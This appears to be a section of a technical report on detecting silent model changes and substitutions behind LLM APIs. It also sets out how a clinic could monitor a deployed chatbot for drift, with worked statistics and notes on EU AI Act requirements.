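*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needs only the text of the answers, which it compares with a reference sample. That sample can come from the same API at an earlier date, to test for drift, or from a trusted copy of the model, to test whether a hosting company serves what it advertises.

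The hard part is choosing how to measure the distance between texts. A test for exact matches may find none in a small sample of long answers. Marking answers right or wrong misses any change that doesn't affect accuracy. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. "Take two tablets daily" and "Take two capsules daily" match at three of four positions, if each word is one token. If answers from the same batch match at more positions than answers from different batches, the two batches probably come from different distributions.

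With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, each a version of Meta's Llama served by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

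Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly monitoring needs thousands a year. Re-running a benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4, is more expensive still. Daily-Bench, the project that stopped after 40 days, cost $5 a day. Benchmarks can also miss compressed weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

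### Log probability tracking

A much cheaper method comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that support this usually return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request to build up a batch, and do the same at a later date.
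3. Average each token's log probability over each batch. If a token is missing from one of the lists, use the lowest value on that list, since the token's own value can't be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences.
5. Run a permutation test on the result.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.30, −1.60 and −3.10 in the reference sample, and −0.42, −1.45 and −3.40 a month later. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.19. Log probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests because of rounding, and the permutation test checks whether 0.19 is larger than this fluctuation would explain.

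Even the one-letter prompt "x" can reveal that a model has changed, because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout the model, which affects its answer to almost any prompt. The longest prompt Chauvin and colleagues tried, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

They compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The score in the table is the probability that a changed model shows a larger distance than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

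| Method | What it compares | Score | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark re-testing | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | 6% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | 50% | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example conversation. Its overall lead over the benchmark is within the margin of error, so its sensitivity to small changes and its low price are the stronger results. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

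The yearly costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. Judging by the paper's token counts, they cover only one answer per prompt each hour, so a batch of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting ten new answers every hour would cost about $1.40 a year with log probabilities and nearly $1,500 with model equality testing.

### What four months of tracking found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each run of 24 answers with the next 24, and flagged a change only if the distance between the two runs was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A distance of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule is much stricter than the laboratory test, and a single step of fine-tuning would probably not have triggered it.

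Even so, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes. Anyone can download such a model's weights and keep them unchanged, but a company that hosts the model still chooses the software, hardware and degree of compression.

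None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints changed. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have had about six changes while under observation, so the result is probably not due to luck. It supports OpenAI's statement that it does not silently change the models in its API, at least for changes large enough to cross the threshold. One GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure did change, as did xAI's Grok 4.

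No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests APIs that return only text by using border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are nearly tied. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, and at a low temperature that changes the answers completely. The table shows how a token's probability changes when a change in the model raises that token's logit by 0.01.

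| Temperature | Token that was tied with one other | Token that already led by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | stays at 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | stays at almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | stays at almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% to almost 100% | stays at almost 100% |

The softmax formula explains the pattern. If a change in the model shifts the gap between two logits by δ, the strength of the evidence in one answer is roughly

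p(1 − p) × (δ / T)²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and T is the temperature. For a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25, so halving the temperature makes the evidence four times as strong. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero faster than 1/T² grows, and the evidence disappears. Most prompts are therefore useless for this purpose at temperature zero.

At temperature zero, rounding noise can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the researchers sent very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that got different answers. They found at least one on up to 78% of 131 endpoints, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. The search has to be repeated for each model, because a prompt that produces a tie in one model is hardly more likely than any other to do so in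 a different model.

The tester then sends each border input 50 times to build the reference sample, and a few more times at each later check. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token from the reference sample is missing from the new answers. But with two tied tokens and three new answers, this rule gives a false alarm 25% of the time, because all three answers will be the same with probability 2 × (½)³ even if the model hasn't changed. With five border inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 76%.

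Chauvin and colleagues therefore average a distance over the five prompts. For a tied pair, the distance is the change in one token's share since the reference sample. Three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. An unchanged endpoint with exact ties averages 0.25 and reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts each give three identical answers, which happens about once in 1,000 checks. Before counting a change, the researchers also required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

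This rule makes false alarms rare but misses some real changes. If an update broke only three of the five ties, the average would be about 0.4 and the rule would miss the update. The rule also cannot flag a change in the first or last few days of monitoring.

In daily checks over 23 days, the researchers found persistent changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. A developer who kept using the old name and did not read the changelog would have had no warning. Changes to DeepSeek-V3 at two other companies may have been similar swaps.

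Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common.

On altered copies of nine open models, a complete hourly check using border inputs scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

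### Model-substitution audits

An endpoint can be stable and still run a different model from the one the provider advertises. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this substitution from a change within an endpoint whose model the provider still regards as the same. Substitution audits compare the endpoint with a trusted source of the advertised model or with a library of known models.

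Substitution is a particular worry with unofficial resellers, which attract customers who can't afford the official APIs or live in countries where they aren't offered. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. They used a fingerprinting program, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to set questions. Its guess didn't match the advertised model at 11 of the 24 endpoints. At two of the resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

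Four of the 11 mismatches look less like fraud because the program identified a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to make that swap. The program may have confused closely related models, or the resellers may have been careless. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, the program wrongly reported a mismatch 3% of the time when the endpoint was serving the advertised model.

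The largest drop in quality occurred where the fingerprinting program detected no swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the program identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Something other than the model's identity, such as its settings, may have been responsible, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

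The newest test, from October 2026, checks relays, which resell access to many companies' models through one API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. They ask each of five questions 50 times, compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint, and combine the five results into one p-value. The paper reports costs for four models, ranging from $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

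Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another. The substitutions were clearly distinguishable from honest service, even within families such as Claude and DeepSeek. In these controlled tests, the researchers chose which model answered, so the results do not show how often real relays secretly substitute models.

A relay that serves the right model can also fail an audit. When the researchers told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in JSON (a structured data format), the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes to its settings. A failed audit therefore shows that the relay's answers differ from the official ones, but not that the relay has swapped the model.

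*AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents by comparing how often a model chooses each of the tools available to it.

Compressed versions of a model are harder to detect than different models. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. If the weights are public, an auditor can learn more from each answer by running a local copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks how the API's tokens rank among the local model's probabilities. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT-6, because they have no copy to run.

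### Evasion

A dishonest provider can recognise test queries and send only those to the advertised model. Repeated requests containing only the letter "x" are easy to spot. Border inputs are harder to list in advance because they differ between models, but the same five prompts arriving every day would also stand out. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company, but probably not an anonymous reseller.

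A provider can also hide a swap by sending only some requests to a different model. When a compressed model wrote only 20% of the answers, model equality testing flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that used only the original model. Testing more answers would make the swap easier to detect. Miao and colleagues simulated relays that used a different model for a fixed share of requests, and could estimate that share to within about six percentage points from 250 answers. They assumed that the relay did not treat test queries differently.

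Accidental faults can go unnoticed for the same reason. A routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests, so an audit of 250 requests would have included about two affected ones, too few to change the overall distribution.

Trusted hardware could provide stronger evidence than any test of the answers. Some chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce a signed statement of which software and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install the system and let outsiders check the statements, so customers cannot use this method without the provider's cooperation.

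### Changes that do no harm

Many of the differences these tests detect are harmless. At one endpoint in the log probability study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, Stability Monitor. The system sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers to embeddings and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The model's advice may well have been equally good before and after the switch.

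Some endpoints are never stable enough for an alarm to be very informative. Leshin and colleagues found that almost every check of the model Kimi K2 on DeepInfra triggered a new alarm in November 2025, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change.

A test that detects no change doesn't prove that the model is the same. Tests of the first token can miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner. These tests also don't measure whether the answers have become worse, so someone has to grade the answers to find out.

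### Access to models and chat products

The cheapest methods, which rely on log probabilities or one-token requests, work on a shrinking part of the market. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, or 23%. That September, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when developers reached them through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests. OpenAI's newer models do not return log probabilities when they reason.

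Border inputs work only at a temperature close to zero, which several leading models no longer accept. At a temperature of 1, a broken tie hardly changes the answers. The tester must also see the first token the model writes, so the method failed on two Amazon endpoints where the model reasoned first and the API hid the reasoning.

Neither method works on ordinary chat products, which don't return log probabilities or let users set the temperature. Tests that need only text could work there, though each answer would need a new conversation with memory turned off. The 2026 test by Cantor and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a research team can collect enough answers from chat products. Such tests would measure the combined effect of the model, system prompt, routing and search, so the cause of a change would be harder to trace, but the results would be closer to what users experience.

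Providers could make some of this testing unnecessary by publishing the exact version in use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked seven companies that offer both an API and a chat product, and found that none discloses which dated snapshot the chat product runs. They also found no API provider that lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to a solution. It labels each version with a code computed from the version's contents, so any change produces a new code.

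Contracts can discourage testing too. Six of the nine API providers in the same study either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test these systems in good faith for research, auditing or regulation.

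## How to monitor a deployed chatbot for drift

An organisation that runs a chatbot on another company's model needs to know whether its users are getting worse answers than before, not only whether the model has changed. It can grade answers against its own rules and read its own logs, which an outsider can't do. But the provider still decides when the model changes.

There is no accepted standard for monitoring a deployed chatbot for drift. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners lacked baselines, thresholds for action and trusted tools, and were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. How often to test was still an open question.

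The procedure below combines standard statistics with lessons from the few published accounts. Its running example is a hypothetical clinic whose chatbot tells patients how urgently to seek care.

### A fixed question set

The clinic writes 50 questions and never changes their wording. Twenty describe emergencies, twenty describe borderline cases, and ten describe minor complaints. Most of the questions cover emergencies and borderline cases because an unsafe answer there does the most harm. The minor complaints test whether the chatbot is overcautious, since one that sent everyone to hospital would pass every emergency question. Some questions describe the same symptom in different words. For each question, clinicians write down in advance what would make an answer unsafe.

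The set should include questions that the chatbot has never got wrong, because the clinic wants to catch the first unsafe answer about chest pain. Researchers who compare models have a different aim and often avoid such questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, for example, Xu and Wu (2026) chose tests on which the models were right only some of the time.

Fifty questions can't cover every danger. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a test set built by hand around anticipated failures, and notes that chatbots have no equivalent of the usual coverage measures in software testing. The clinic should therefore add questions drawn from complaints and near misses, and report their results separately until it has a reference sample for them.

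Staff who edit the chatbot's instructions should see only some of the test questions, perhaps 35 of the 50. If the chatbot improves on those but not on the other 15, the edits have probably tailored its answers to the questions staff saw without improving its advice in general. The provider still receives every question, so the clinic's contract should forbid training on them.

### The reference sample and the schedule

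The clinic submits each question twice a day at varying hours, which gives 100 answers a day and 700 a week. The answers from at least the first week form the reference sample. A single day is too short because the chatbot may behave unusually that day, as Claude Opus 5 did on five days of Vasilyev's study. Four weeks would be better because of the alarm rule described below.

The test questions should go through the same app, instructions, document search and filters as a patient's questions, each in a new conversation with no stored memories. The clinic needs to mark this traffic so that it doesn't set off real emergency referrals, but the mark must not reach the model. Sending a smaller batch straight to the provider's API makes faults easier to trace later. Between full batches, the clinic can run a cheap change detector every hour to trigger extra tests. Chauvin and colleagues suggest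 using log probability tracking this way.

The most detailed published account of a routine monitoring programme comes from Yellow.ai, a company that sells chatbots to businesses. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes daily tests of 35 customer-service chatbots over three weeks. The system replays scripted conversations, has GPT-4.1 grade them, and drafts a fix to the chatbot's instructions if a test fails. The paper reports no failures in 99% of the daily test runs, which implies that about seven of the 735 runs had failures.

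Their design has two weaknesses that the clinic should avoid. The tests use a simulation of the product with invented tool results, so they can miss faults in the live product. The system also treats any new test failure as drift. The most complex chatbots had 112 tests on average. If each test passed 99.9% of the time, at least one would fail by chance on about 11% of days, and the system would then rewrite instructions that had nothing wrong with them.

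Every answer needs a log entry with the time, the model name requested, the model name and fingerprint returned, the reasoning effort, any documents the chatbot retrieved, and the versions of the app, the instructions and the grader. Żatuchin recommends logging the endpoint, model and snapshot date for every call. The files for one of his own older data sets record neither the temperature nor the model version, and two manuscripts give different temperatures for it, 0.3 and 0.7, so nobody can now tell which is right.

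### How many answers are enough

To compare the share of unsafe answers in two periods, the clinic needs roughly this many answers in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that are unsafe before and after the change. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The numbers in the table come from a slightly more exact version of the formula.

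| Rise in unsafe answers | Answers needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 5% | about 590 |
| 2% to 10% | about 140 |

The clinic's 700 answers a week are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 5%, but detecting a rise to 3% would take more than five weeks of data. If the reference sample is four times the size of each later batch, only about 460 new answers are needed to detect the rise to 5%.

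For failures that should never happen, the clinic can use the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,740 runs with one failure.

The rule holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, 3,000 runs with nothing flagged show only that the failure rate is below about 2 in 1,000.

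### When repeated runs count as independent

These calculations assume independent answers, but the clinic has only 50 questions and asks each one 14 times a week. Whether it can treat the 700 answers as independent depends on what it wants to claim.

If the claim is that the chatbot has become worse on these 50 questions, repeated runs count as separate observations, because each run is a new conversation. The questions are the same in both periods, so only the variation between runs matters. The runs are not independent if the service returns stored answers or if they all take place during an hour when the service is performing badly, so the clinic spreads them out over time.

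If the claim is about questions patients might ask next month, the 14 runs of one question overlap heavily in what they reveal. The effective number of answers is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between questions. With 700 answers, 14 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only 93. It can never rise above 100 at that correlation, however often the clinic repeats the same 50 questions. More questions would help much more than more runs.

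NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its statistical guidance on AI tests, also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar new questions. In its analysis of 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions, but not when the analysis included the uncertainty from choosing those questions.

### Setting the alarm

A test at the 1% level, run every hour (8,760 times a year), would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop responding to them. A stricter level reduces the false alarms but makes each test less likely to detect a modest rise. As *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a monitor has to balance false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change.

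The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, improves this balance by adding up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

Here xₜ is the number of unsafe answers on day t, and r is a reference value between the normal number and the number the clinic wants to detect. The total starts at zero and can't fall below it. The clinic normally sees two unsafe answers per 100 and wants to catch a rise to five, so it sets r at 3 and raises the alarm when the total reaches 6.

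| Day | Unsafe answers out of 100 | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 3 | 6 (alarm) |

A single day would need seven unsafe answers to fail a test at the 1% level, and no day in this run had that many. With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once every 15 months if the true rate of unsafe answers stays at 2%. If the rate rises to 5%, the alarm comes after 3.6 days on average.

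The chart's accuracy depends heavily on knowing the normal rate. If 14 of the 700 answers in a reference week are unsafe, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be 3%. At 3%, the chart would raise a false alarm about every three weeks. Four weeks of reference data narrow the plausible range to between 1.5% and 2.6%.

Another option is a sequential test that remains valid however often staff check it. To test whether the unsafe rate is still 2%, the clinic starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.5 after every unsafe answer (5% ÷ 2%) and by 0.969 after every safe one (95% ÷ 98%). If the rate is still 2%, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The clinic can therefore check the score after every answer and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

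If the rate is 5% from the start, detecting the rise takes about 200 answers. But the total shrinks while nothing is wrong, so detecting the same rise after one normal week would typically take more than 700 answers. One remedy is to start a new test every day and add up the totals. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms, which CUSUM users also use to choose their threshold.

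*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares such methods on scores from a grading model. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one data set and 67% on another. A betting test did so in 3%. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, also raised few false alarms, but it detected a subtle real change in only 8% of streams on the first data set and 40% on the second, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test. Li designed the betting test, and how well CUSUM methods perform depends on their settings, so a CUSUM tuned to the change that matters to the clinic could still work well.

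### The standard tools in industry

According to Żatuchin, commercial monitoring tools have settled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the population stability index. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of answers below each length. The population stability index sorts answers into categories and adds up

(a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

over all of them, where a and b are a category's new and old shares. A common rule of thumb treats a total below 0.1 as stable.

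The population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are useful for noticing that answers have become longer or that the mix of urgency levels has shifted, but they are poor at detecting rare dangerous answers. If unsafe answers rise from 2% to 5%, the index is only 0.028, well within the "stable" range. With 700 answers in each period, a gap must be about seven percentage points to reach significance on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and this one is only three. Running either one every hour also makes false alarms more likely.

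### When the grader changes

If a language model grades the answers, an update to the grader can look like a change in the chatbot. Li replaced one Gemini grader with another and found that most scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the same grader to be stricter lowered some scores by up to 0.23. A newer grader can also misjudge individual cases that the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found this in models that judge search results, even where their overall agreement with humans improved.

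The clinic should pin the grader to a snapshot, or run an open model on its own machines so that no provider can retire it. It should also save every answer so that, if it has to replace the grader, it can regrade the old answers and put the whole history on one scale.

To detect changes the clinic didn't make, Li keeps a fixed set of human-graded answers and has the current grader score them regularly. A change in the chatbot can't affect these saved answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. Li attributes the problem to the grader if this check raises an alarm before the main monitor or soon after it.

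The check on the grader has to detect changes about as quickly as the main monitor does. With 200 saved answers and one check for every five new answers, Li's system correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 simulated runs of a large grader change on one data set. With 50 saved answers and one check for every 20 new answers, it wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 48 of the 60 runs.

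*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a second model to label the answers and a small number of human labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

### Changed users and hidden failures

The same paper simulated a worsening chatbot by giving an unchanged model harder questions. A monitor that only checks live conversations would raise an alarm here, and staff could easily blame the provider. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients ask about serious symptoms and get unsafe advice 10% of the time, while the others get it 1% of the time. The overall rate of unsafe advice is 1.9%. If a flu outbreak raises the share of serious questions to 30%, the overall rate almost doubles to 3.7%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

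*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, separates changes in a system's inputs from changes in its behaviour. The clinic can do this by tracking live conversations as well as its fixed set of questions. If the rate of unsafe advice rises only in the live conversations, the patients' questions have probably changed. The clinic still has to act, because more patients are getting unsafe advice, and it should add the new kinds of question to its fixed set.

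An average can also hide a sharp decline on a single question. Suppose the chatbot gave no unsafe answers to one emergency question in the reference week, but now gives them in nine of 14 runs. If nothing else has changed, the overall rate of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 3.3%, and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.13. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives about 0.0006 for that question alone. That is below the stricter threshold of 0.001 that the clinic needs because it is testing 50 questions at once.

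With four clean reference weeks, five unsafe answers out of 14 would be enough, which is another reason to collect a longer reference sample. Li found a similar advantage in monitoring each topic separately, which detected a mild decline in only one topic that a monitor pooling all topics never detected.

Even with separate tests, a question that got no unsafe answers in 14 runs could still get one about 19% of the time. The clinic should run its few most dangerous questions much more often than the rest, and a clinician should read every answer that the grader marks unsafe.

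### What to do after an alarm

The clinic first confirms the alarm by running the affected questions again, perhaps 50 times each. It should judge only the new answers, because the old ones triggered the alarm partly by being unusually bad. If the unsafe answers could injure someone, the clinic should restrict the chatbot immediately and confirm the alarm afterwards, because a missed heart attack does much more harm than a few hours of unnecessary restriction.

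The next step is to find out which layer changed.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Grade saved reference answers again | A changed grader |
| Run the previous version of the clinic's app and instructions | A fault in the clinic's own update |
| Repeat the question with the documents from an earlier run | Changed search results or source documents |
| Send the questions straight to the provider's API and compare with earlier direct requests | A change on the provider's side |
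| Use the same snapshot on another cloud platform | A fault in one platform's servers |

When a change on the provider's side alters the chatbot's answers, the clinic may never learn exactly what changed. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that new weights, a different safety policy and a server change can look the same from outside. Changes can also overlap. In spring 2026, Anthropic quickly ruled out its API as the source of Claude Code's problems, but the three faults affected different users on different dates, and the company at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. The clinic should give patients and staff an easy way to report a bad answer along with the full conversation.

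If the clinic's own update caused the problem, the clinic can restore the old version. It can return to an earlier model only while the provider still offers that model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public GitHub projects and estimates that 82% of switches from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of these projects were probably not in active use, but in others the failure was hard to see. For example, a program that identified dog breeds hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

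The clinic therefore needs a fallback model that it tests as regularly as the main one. If neither is safe, it can block the affected topics, show fixed advice written by clinicians, or pass those patients to a nurse. It should decide in advance who has the authority to do this, since participants in NIST's workshops were unsure who could act on a problem once someone had found it.

The clinic also has to tell anyone who may have received unsafe advice, along with any regulator it has a duty to inform. It can use its logs to find patients who asked similar questions while the fault was active. Anthropic published an explanation and reset its subscribers' usage limits, but a clinician needs to call any patient who was wrongly told to stay at home.

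### Testing before an upgrade

Many changes are predictable because providers announce when they will retire a model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that must move them to new models about once a year. Tursio, another software company, needed a couple of months for its first such move. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), a fixed procedure reduced this to a couple of weeks. Tursio runs a set of tests on the new model, adjusts the failing prompts until every test passes, and then checks the existing workload.

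Few developers appear to work this way. In Kim's study, only 4.5% of the messages describing a model change mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

A better average score is not enough reason to upgrade. Xu and Wu asked three successive GPT models the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by a statistically significant 20 percentage points or more.

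| Upgrade and test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
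| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved the answers to some questions and worsened others. Xu and Wu picked tests that were difficult for the models, so an easier set would probably show fewer changes.

Comparing one answer from each model is a poor way to find the questions that got worse. Across all comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable declines. About half of all right-to-wrong changes were on questions that had not reliably declined.

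The grading rules also affect the result. Sol's 3.9-point decline in following instructions nearly disappeared when the grader ignored small formatting differences. Such a decline matters to the clinic mainly if its software reads the urgency level from a fixed place in the answer.

The clinic should use Xu and Wu's method with two changes. It should set a lower threshold for emergencies, because a 20-point threshold would miss a rise in unsafe answers from 0% to 15%. It should also alternate between the old and new models during testing. Xu and Wu tested the models one after another over two weeks, so a temporary server fault could have affected only one of them.

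If the new model passes, the clinic can give it to a small share of patients first and collect a new reference sample. The clinic should keep the original limit on unsafe answers, because if each upgrade were judged only against the previous version, a series of small declines could each pass and together make the advice less safe.

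## What reliability to require where mistakes are costly

The clinic has to choose its own limit on unsafe answers. The EU's AI Act, US medical device rules and US bank guidance all deal with the reliability of AI systems, but none sets a number for how often repeated answers must agree. Most of their requirements don't apply to general consumer chatbots.

### What current rules require

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a consistency requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often two runs give the same answer. On a plain reading, a system that is right 90% of the time every month performs consistently,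 even if its answer to the same question changes from run to run.

The Act doesn't define "appropriate". Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the required level should rise as systems improve. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology bodies and others. That work could eventually produce a figure for repeatability.

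After a high-risk system is sold, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of this data. The article doesn't specify how often to test.

Neither article binds anyone yet. Both were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products.

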